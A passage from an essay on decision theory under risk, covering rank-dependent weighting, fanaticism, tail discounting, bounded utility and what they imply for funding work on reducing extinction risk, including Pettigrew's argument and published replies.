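With w(p) = p², the total is finite. The chance of winning at least 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ and the chance of winning more is 1/2ⁿ, so the prize 2ⁿ has a weight of 1/4ⁿ⁻¹ − 1/4ⁿ = 3/4ⁿ. It therefore adds 3/2ⁿ to the total, which comes to 3. But if the prizes are 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, each one adds 3 and the total is infinite again.

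Cumulative prospect theory does worse than expected utility here. With the 1992 estimates, the value of a gain of x dollars is x^0.88 and the weight of a small probability p is close to p^0.61. A prize of 2ⁿ dollars adds an amount roughly proportional to 2^(0.88n) × 2^(−0.61n) = 2^(0.27n), which increases with every round, so the total is infinite. It would be finite only if the exponent of the value function were smaller than that of the weighting function. Without the weights, the same value function would make the game worth about $16.

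An infinite score means a game is better than any prize it could pay. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical theory has this problem, given transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) and a weak dominance principle. For any payoff x₀, fanaticism guarantees a payoff x₁ so good that a 1/2 chance of it beats x₀ for sure, a payoff x₂ so good that a 1/4 chance of it beats x₁ for sure, and so on. A game that pays xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each n ≥ 1, is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for sure. Since this is true for every n, the game is better than each of its own prizes.

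*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) explains that someone with such preferences is easy to exploit. Suppose they hold a ticket to one of these games. They will pay a small fee to swap it for a ticket to a second game, played with a different coin, in which every prize is slightly larger. But once they learn what the second ticket has won, they prefer the first ticket to that prize, whatever it is, and will pay any finite sum to swap back.

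Infinite payoffs make the problem worse. Suppose a fanatic thinks infinite payoffs are better than finite ones. If a tiny chance of some finite payoff is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. The fanatic therefore prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to every finite good, and strictly increasing rank-dependent weights do not prevent this.

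### Flat weights and tail discounting

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, raises a dilemma for Buchak's theory. If people who are unsure which moral theory is true give even a tiny probability to one on which the stakes are enormous, maximizing expected value may commit them to acting on it. Risk-averse weights would reduce that theory's influence. But if w stays above zero for every positive probability, high enough stakes still determine the choice. If w reaches zero for small enough probabilities, the person ignores those probabilities, which causes other problems.

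If w equals zero up to some threshold, it violates Buchak's requirement that w be strictly increasing. With a threshold of one in a million, a one in a billion chance of a thousand years of happy life is ranked no higher than the same chance of a single year. Beckstead and Thomas note that Buchak mentions, but does not endorse, giving extreme outcomes no weight as a response to the St Petersburg game. Setting w to zero for small probabilities also doesn't remove the weight on unlikely catastrophes, which requires w to equal 1 for every probability close enough to 1.

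Tail discounting repairs the fault by giving the most extreme outcomes, up to a small total probability at each end of the ranking, no weight except to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas write it as a version of Buchak's theory in which w rises by only an infinitesimal amount (more than zero but less than any ordinary positive number) near 0 and near 1. Easwaran, by contrast, let weights become infinite to capture extreme caution. Since w still increases everywhere under tail discounting, the chance of a thousand years ranks higher when the options otherwise tie, and the theory respects stochastic dominance. But it drops the requirement that w's values be ordinary real numbers.

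Cutting off the ends of the ranking also works better than ignoring every outcome that is individually unlikely. "Ten years of happy life" could cover a billion slightly different lives, each too improbable to count. A rule that ignored improbable outcomes individually would then ignore the whole prospect. Handa's model had a similar flaw, since it let the value of a gamble depend on how finely someone divides its outcomes.

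Someone has to choose the threshold, and past suggestions vary. Barrett cites the Comte de Buffon, who proposed 1 in 10,000 in 1777, and the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed 1 in 144,768 in 1785. With Buffon's threshold and otherwise unweighted probabilities, the St Petersburg game with prizes of 2ⁿ has a value of about 13.4.

### Bounded utility

The other way to avoid fanaticism is to keep w strictly increasing and bound utility above. If no payoff has a utility above 1, a chance p of any payoff is worth at most w(p). A sure good with utility above w(p) is therefore better, whatever the mugger promises.

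Under expected utility, someone can defend the ceiling on utility as extreme risk aversion. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this defence is unavailable in Buchak's theory, because w already represents the person's attitude to risk. A ceiling would more naturally mean that outcomes themselves stop getting much better. That is hard to believe about saving lives, since life matters as much to the billionth person saved as to the first. Buchak also worried that a ceiling would be ad hoc.

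A ceiling on utility has strange effects even when no probability is small. Suppose someone must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives them either 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life or an hour of misery. The second gives them either 10⁸⁰ extra years or an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years would bring them close enough to the ceiling, they prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery matters more than the additional happy years. A very risk-seeking w could reverse this choice, but it would also make the person take wild risks in ordinary life.

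Barrett describes a case in which a ceiling favors a long shot. Someone is almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that they are alone in it. They can choose either an option that adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the world is big or one that adds a single happy life if it is small. If a world of 10¹⁰ people is near the ceiling, the 10⁶⁰ lives add almost no value, and the second option is better. Barrett calls this worse than fanatical, because it means choosing a tiny chance of a tiny gain over a near-certainty of a vast one. Combining the ceiling with w(p) = p² makes the problem worse, because the small world is the worst case and its weight is twice its probability.

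### The costs of refusing long shots

Beckstead and Thomas open their paper with a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10²¹.

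Each swap seems worth making, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999. With w(p) = p² and utility proportional to years, this multiplies the score by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98, so the person accepts all 50,000 swaps. To stop somewhere without giving up transitivity, a theory must be timid, which means it must sometimes refuse a slightly lower probability of a payoff no matter how much larger the payoff becomes.

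Tail discounting stops the swaps at an odd point. With Buffon's threshold and unbounded utility, the person accepts 9,205 swaps and refuses the next one, however many years the devil adds. By then they have traded a certain year of life for a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance of an enormous number of years, which is not cautious.

Barrett replies that the threshold is vague. Just as no single grain of sand turns a pile into a heap, no single 0.1% cut in a probability seems to make it negligible, though some piles are heaps and some probabilities are clearly negligible. Bottomley and Williamson deny that a large enough prize can always make up for a slightly smaller chance. Vagueness explains why no particular stopping point looks right, but the last acceptable gamble is still very unlikely to pay off.

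Timid theories also make choices depend on things that nobody can affect. Suppose n happy people exist in a distant galaxy with probability p. One option creates a trillion times n people here if those distant people exist. Another creates n people here in some cases where the distant people don't exist, with a total probability less than a trillionth of p. The first option offers a trillion times as many lives with over a trillion times the probability, but Beckstead and Thomas show that a timid theory must, in some case like this, deny that it is better. This is because the first option adds to a payoff that the world may already contain, while the second slightly raises the chance that the world contains any payoff. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) makes a similar point about events in ancient Egypt and concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible compared with the alternatives.

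A curved w can make a choice depend on outcomes the person can't affect, even when it fails to prevent fanaticism. With w(p) = p², 3 utils for sure are better than a coin toss for 10 utils or nothing, which scores 2.5. Now suppose that a distant planet gains 10 utils if the coin lands on the losing side, whichever option the person chooses. The toss then guarantees a total of 10. Taking the 3 gives a total of 3 or 13, which scores only 5.5, so the toss is now better.

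Fanatics cannot avoid this dependence completely either, as Barrett shows with two gambles. A pointer lands left or right with equal chances. The first gamble pays 2 lives on the left and a St Petersburg prize on the right, where coin flips determine whether it pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, with halving probabilities. The second swaps the two sides, so both gambles offer the same chances of every prize. Now suppose the first gamble is also running on a distant planet, decided by the same pointer and coin flips. Choosing the first gamble here gives totals of 4, 8, 16 and so on. Choosing the second gives 6, 10, 18 and so on, with the same probabilities, so the second is now better on any theory that respects stochastic dominance and treats value as unbounded. Fanatics can still ignore distant events when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but Barrett argues that distant events seem just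 as irrelevant when it is infinite.

Baker cites three further objections to ignoring small probabilities. Yoaav Isaacs objects that this practice treats a near-certain penny combined with a tiny chance of doom as just a penny.

Petra Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities either violate dominance or can end up paying for nothing. Barrett illustrates the second problem with two boxes, Risky and Safe, which are both winners with probability 0.1 and otherwise both losers. If they are winners, Risky is equally likely to hold $1m or nothing, and Safe holds $1,000. If they are losers, Risky holds $20 and Safe holds $10. Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold just above 5% ignores the 5% chance of $1m, so they prefer Safe and pay to get it. They then learn whether the boxes are winners. If they are, Risky now has a 50% chance of holding $1m and looks better. If they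 aren't, Risky holds $10 more than Safe. Either way, the person pays again to switch to Risky, which they could have had for free at the start. This should not trouble defenders of RDU much more than the Allais lottery does, since any curved w can produce similar reversals. Fanatics are also poorly placed to make this objection, because the St Petersburg swaps can cost them any finite sum.

Pietro Cibinel's objection is harder to answer. Suppose a charity can save 1,000 lives for certain, while a research project has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. Tail discounting ignores the research. But if there is already a 1% chance that those 10²⁷ lives will exist anyway, the research adds to a probability already too large to ignore, and tail discounting favours it. To prevent this, a theory could discount small chances of *making* an enormous difference, wherever the resulting outcome falls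 in the ranking. Barrett leans towards this view.

However, the change leads to cyclic preferences. A person with a 5% threshold who starts with a sure $1m will give up a 5% chance of the million for a sure $50, then another 5% for another $50. Going back would now raise their chance of the million by 10 percentage points, which is too much to ignore, so they will pay to return to where they began. Barrett accepts this and also accepts that the view sometimes violates stochastic dominance, the principle that Quiggin designed RDU to respect.

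Permissivists hold that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor the rejection of every long shot. They rule out complete fanaticism because of the St Petersburg swaps, and complete resistance to long shots because it too leads to a cycle. In one example, there are a million equally likely lottery tickets, each of which would save a million lives. Someone who completely resists long shots always accepts a one in a million chance of losing a million lives in exchange for one more life saved on every ticket. They add a life to every ticket and take a million from the first, then do the same with the second, and so on. After a million steps, every ticket has gained and lost a million lives and is back where it started, although the person counted each step as an improvement.

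Between these extremes, permissivists allow people to cap utility at any level they like, or to leave some preferences between long shots and safe options unsettled. RDU cannot support complete resistance either, because it gives every option a single score, and a score that rises at each of a million steps must end higher than it began.

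## What rank-dependent weights imply for reducing extinction risk

The dispute over long shots matters in practice because some philosophers and donors give priority to preventing human extinction, even when they can change the risk only slightly. In a well-known 2013 argument for this priority, Nick Bostrom estimated that a civilization spread among the stars could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he argued, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His figures multiply to 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times that total.

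Christian Tarsney quotes this passage in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) and thinks it will strike many people as fanatical. A weighting function like w(p) = p² shrinks small probabilities, but it barely affects the argument because the probability of survival is not small.

### Small changes to large probabilities

Humanity already has some chance of surviving, and a donation to reduce extinction risk raises it only slightly, whereas Pascal has no chance of the mugger's prize unless he pays. Voting is like donating in this respect, since a candidate is rarely certain to lose without your vote.

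Suppose extinction has value 0 and probability q, and a good future has value V and probability 1 − q. Under RDU the prospect is worth w(1 − q)V. Cutting the risk by a small amount d raises this to w(1 − q + d)V, so the gain is roughly dV times the slope of w at 1 − q and doesn't depend on the value of w near zero.

With w(p) = p² the slope at p is 2p, so the cut is worth about 2(1 − q)dV. This is 1.8 times the cut's expected value if q = 0.1, equal to it if q = 0.5, and 0.2 times it if q = 0.9. The gain falls to d²V, as it does with the mugger, only when extinction is otherwise certain. Someone with these cautious weights cares *more* than an expected utility maximizer about reducing a low risk of extinction, because extinction is then the unlikely worst case. With the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gains, the cut is worth about 1.3 times its expected value at q = 0.1 and about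 0.5 times at q = 0.5.

The weights do reduce Bostrom's figure if the enormous future is unlikely. Suppose the probability of extinction, q, is 0.1, and only 1% of the futures in which humanity survives contain 10⁵² lives, and the rest contain comparatively few. The chance of the enormous future is then 0.9%, where the slope of the weighting function is 0.018. The tiny cut in extinction risk is worth about 1.8 × 10²⁸ lives instead of 10³⁰, which is still far more than everyone now alive.

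Tail discounting doesn't help much either, for the reason Cibinel gave: it ignores only the ends of the ranking, and a small cut in a 10% risk of extinction changes the middle. The threshold matters only if extinction is almost certain or almost impossible. Asteroids big enough to threaten humanity hit the Earth about once every 150 million years, a chance of roughly 1 in 1.5 million per century. If that were the only danger, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude it. But if other dangers already put the risk of extinction at 1%, removing the asteroid risk counts in full.

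Bounded utility can also favour tiny reductions in extinction risk. If the value of humanity's future will probably be close to the upper bound, saving one more life adds almost no utility, but avoiding extinction still adds a lot.

Tarsney argues that anyone who wants to resist such long shots in general needs a stronger principle, namely that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever the two outcomes and however likely they already were. This principle leads to the cycle with the million lottery tickets. The proof assumes only that every outcome could be better, that getting a better outcome for sure is better than getting a worse one for sure, and that preferences should not be cyclic.

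Someone could accept the cycle. Tarsney points out that a person who ignores only differences below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so they would be hard to exploit. He still considers accepting the cycle a serious drawback.

### Pettigrew's challenge

The discussion so far has treated extinction as the worst outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers what follows if some futures are worse. He addresses longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and making that future good. He grants their view that the value of an outcome is its total human pleasure minus pain, but replaces expected utility with Buchak's theory.

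A donor can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the risk of extinction, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity. There are four possible futures. One util is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
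| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and spreads that probability across the other futures in proportion to their existing probabilities. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation does the reverse. The gift to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion utils, whereas saving a hundred young children for certain would add only around 7,000 years of life.

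Pettigrew then uses w(p) = p^1.5, which he regards as moderately cautious. With this weighting, a coin toss between 100 utils and nothing is worth about 35 utils. The Quiet End Foundation now ranks first and the Happy Future Fund last.

The slope of w explains the reversal. The long happy future is the best outcome and has a probability of 1 in 100,000, where the slope is about 0.0047. The miserable future is the worst outcome, where the slope is 1.5. Extra probability of the miserable future therefore gets about 316 times as much weight as extra probability of the happy one, but the happy future is only 100 times as likely. A gift to the Happy Future Fund gains about 4.8 million utils from the happy future and 1.5 million from the mediocre one, but loses 15.2 million from the miserable one.

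Pettigrew finds that the ranking holds for any probability of extinction, and under large changes in how much a gift affects that probability. It is more sensitive to other assumptions. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the Happy Future Fund would rank higher, although with w(p) = p^1.6 it would still rank lower at 8 times the value. The result also weakens if both charities spend part of the money on improving whatever future there is.

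The most important assumption may be that a long happy future is very unlikely. If the miserable future stays 100 times less likely than the happy one, the ranking reverses once the happy future's chance exceeds about 1 in 10,000 under w(p) = p^1.5, or about 1 in 100 under w(p) = p². Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of a long happy future can therefore be quite risk-averse and still support the Happy Future Fund.

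Tail discounting also reverses the result. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, both extreme futures are ignored, and the choice depends on how a mediocre future compares with extinction. The Happy Future Fund then gains about a million utils.

Pettigrew's second argument extends the conclusion to people who are not risk-averse. He imagines a climber who leads a roped group of eight and has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend, and infers that when a choice could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

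Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. In the 2022 paper, Pettigrew leaves open whether to reject the longtermists' view of value, their ethics or something else. In the version published in *The Monist*, Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very risk-averse person has better options than hastening extinction. Someone who mainly fears a miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting probability from a miserable future to a happy or mediocre one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. They also doubt that extinction could happen peacefully. Because people want children, realistic routes to extinction would involve violence or disaster, which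 could make a miserable future more likely.

This is a strong objection to acting on the argument, but it doesn't explain why the Happy Future Fund should rank above doing nothing. Under Pettigrew's numbers, the fund still ranks lower.

Their other objections concern the second argument. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent would explain the common intuition about the climber more naturally. They do not claim that such a duty exists, but if it explains the intuition, the case gives no special reason to favour cautious attitudes. They add that our choices can affect which attitudes future people have. Suppose a child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious, while a different child born later would certainly have a merely satisfactory life and would grow up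 to love risk. Whichever child you have, that child's attitude to risk favours having had the other.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew should not apply people's risk attitudes to total welfare. Respecting two people's attitudes seems to require giving each of them the gamble they would choose. In Mogensen's example, two policies produce the same total welfare on every lottery ticket, but one gives both people the option they prefer in an Allais choice. Applying w to total welfare makes the policies equally good, so it ignores these preferences. Applying w to each person's own prospects would fix this, but the method breaks down for people who exist in only some possible futures, because they have no welfare to include in the others. This is a problem for the choice between extinction and survival, which determines whether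 many people ever exist.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that risk-averse weights can undermine a reason for *delaying* extinction. Suppose our planet and another will both become utopias worth 100 utils each with probability 0.7, or dystopias worth −100 each with probability 0.3. With w(p) = p², one planet's gamble scores −2, which is worse than the 0 for an empty planet. If humanity ends itself now, the other planet's gamble goes ahead, which scores −2. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of developing a way to prevent that gamble too, before ending itself as planned. Waiting scores −15.5, although certain prevention would score 0. Waiting lowers the probability of the utopia to 0.35, and the new middle outcome reduces the utopia's weight more than the dystopia's. Someone with these weights who considers the gamble unacceptable must therefore turn down a chance to stop it, even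 though waiting has no other effect.

### Caution about one's own difference

Pettigrew applies caution to how the world turns out, but many donors worry about the risk that their own gift achieves nothing. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Hilary Greaves said that people who want to be confident of making a difference should avoid extinction work, because the chance that one person's contribution changes the outcome is minuscule. She distinguished this desire from ordinary risk aversion, which concerns outcomes.

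How much a cautious donor values reducing extinction risk depends heavily on whether the weights apply to how the world turns out or to the difference the donor makes. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, a gift lowers that probability by 10⁻¹⁰, and w(p) = p². In the first case, the gift is worth 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ V. In the second, it counts as a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of V and otherwise nothing, so it is worth only 10⁻²⁰ V.

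Caution about the difference one makes therefore has the effect that people might have hoped ordinary rank-dependent weights would have. But *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that this caution conflicts with wanting the world to be better, because it can violate stochastic dominance. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the world will contain 0 or 10 utils if you do nothing. One act adds 1 util either way, giving 1 or 11. Another swaps the good and bad cases and adds 2, giving 12 or 2. The second act stochastically dominates the first, since it gives equal chances of 2 and 12 rather than 1 and 11. But compared with doing nothing, the second act gains 12 or loses 8, which scores −3 with w(p) = p², while the first scores 1, so someone cautious about their own difference would choose the first.

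Greaves and colleagues also find that such preferences can be collectively self-defeating. Suppose a thousand donors can each either save one life for certain or take one of a thousand tickets, exactly one of which saves 10,000 lives. With w(p) = p², each donor values a ticket at only 0.01 lives, so they all choose to save one life for certain. Together they save 1,000 people, when taking the tickets would have saved 10,000.

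*Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests repairs such as comparing the sorted outcomes of two acts, so that it no longer matters which side of the coin produces which outcome. This solves the problem in the coin example, but the post warns that most of the repaired views let a third option affect the comparison between two others, and that they could support risky bets even more strongly than risk neutrality does. Wanting to have an effect is reasonable for a donor, but it is a poor guide to which gifts do the most good.

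### Background uncertainty

A choice usually affects only part of what a person cares about. The rest is uncertain too, and this background uncertainty can remove most of the caution that a curved w produces.

The person described earlier, with w(p) = p², values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25. If the person's other income is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000, independently of the coin, and the outcome is total income, the toss is worth $49.75. The other income mostly determines where each outcome ranks, so winning and losing the toss are both spread across the whole ranking. The high and low slopes of w therefore average out to almost exactly 1.

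This causes trouble for Buchak's theory, which is supposed to apply to everything the person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, rebuilt the Allais choices by replacing each fixed prize with a bell curve of possible outcomes, since someone guaranteed a million may still have a good or a bad life. Buchak's model no longer produced the Allais preferences, which were a main reason for adopting the theory, and on one natural way of setting up the gambles it produced risk-seeking preferences. Buchak offered two replies in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), and Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, disputed both replies on technical and philosophical grounds.

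In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) develops stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice. He argues that with enough background uncertainty, an option with higher expected value often stochastically dominates its rivals, in which case every theory that satisfies stochastic dominance requires choosing it.

Suppose one option saves one life for certain, and another offers a chance p of a future worth an enormous number of lives. Suppose also that the value of everything else, including past people, animals and distant aliens, is uncertain by about a trillion lives. The sure life brings total value up to a given level near the middle of that range only if everything else falls short by less than one life, which has a chance of about one in a trillion. The long shot succeeds with probability p and can then make up a much larger shortfall, so if p is well above one in a trillion,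 it is more likely to bring the total up to that level. For this to hold at extreme levels too, the background value must have heavy tails, meaning that extremely good or bad totals do not become unlikely as quickly as they do under a bell curve.

When these conditions hold, RDU with any strictly increasing w requires taking the long shot, as do tail discounting and bounded utility. But if p is well below one in a trillion, the long shot does not dominate, however large the payoff.

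Tarsney has since applied this to charity. Saving a life through the best public health programmes costs about $3,500. On one optimistic estimate, $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so $3,500 would cut it by 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A more conservative estimate gives 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. If only 1% of the futures in which humanity survives are enormously valuable, both figures fall by a factor of 100. Spending the $3,500 on reducing extinction risk then dominates saving one life if the background is uncertain by more than about 300 billion lives on the optimistic estimate, or 700 trillion on the conservative one.

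Tarsney thinks the real uncertainty is probably large enough, mainly because so many animals have lived and we know so little about their welfare. But the argument does not apply to every small risk. For example, the chance that you are carrying an unknown disease that could end humanity is probably too small for dominance to require you to wear protective equipment to work every day.

The conclusion depends on adding up value across the whole universe, including the past. People who think the welfare of extinct animals is irrelevant to where they should donate will find this a strange reason to fund work on reducing extinction risk. They can reject the argument by denying that dominance should apply to such totals.

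Background uncertainty also does not answer Pettigrew's argument. In his model the stakes are 10¹⁹ years of life in either direction, and an uncertainty of a few trillion lives is tiny by comparison. The Happy Future Fund would dominate only if the background uncertainty were on a scale similar to those stakes. Background uncertainty makes people with curved weights nearly risk-neutral about modest stakes, but they keep most of their caution about the largest ones.

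### Whether extinction work is a long shot

Some people deny that extinction work involves tiny probabilities. Lewis (2023), in *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that pilots and engineers routinely guard against risks of around one in a million, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would cost $10 million on the optimistic estimate above and $25 billion on the conservative one, so a large foundation's chance of preventing extinction might be comparable to the risks Lewis describes, while a small donor's would not be. In the case of AI, people often answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that disaster is quite likely. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, replies that the relevant probability is the chance that *you* prevent it. Suppose God will toss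 a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in return for your wallet. The 50% risk of hell doesn't make the stranger any more believable. Ordinary rank-dependent weights don't discount the stranger's offer, since w(p) = p² has a slope of 1 at one half and gives the offer its full expected value. Thornley nonetheless thinks that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is far from negligible, because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. A reader of Thornley's post objected that work on AI safety also has some chance of causing the catastrophe, and Thornley agreed that this chance has to be counted too.
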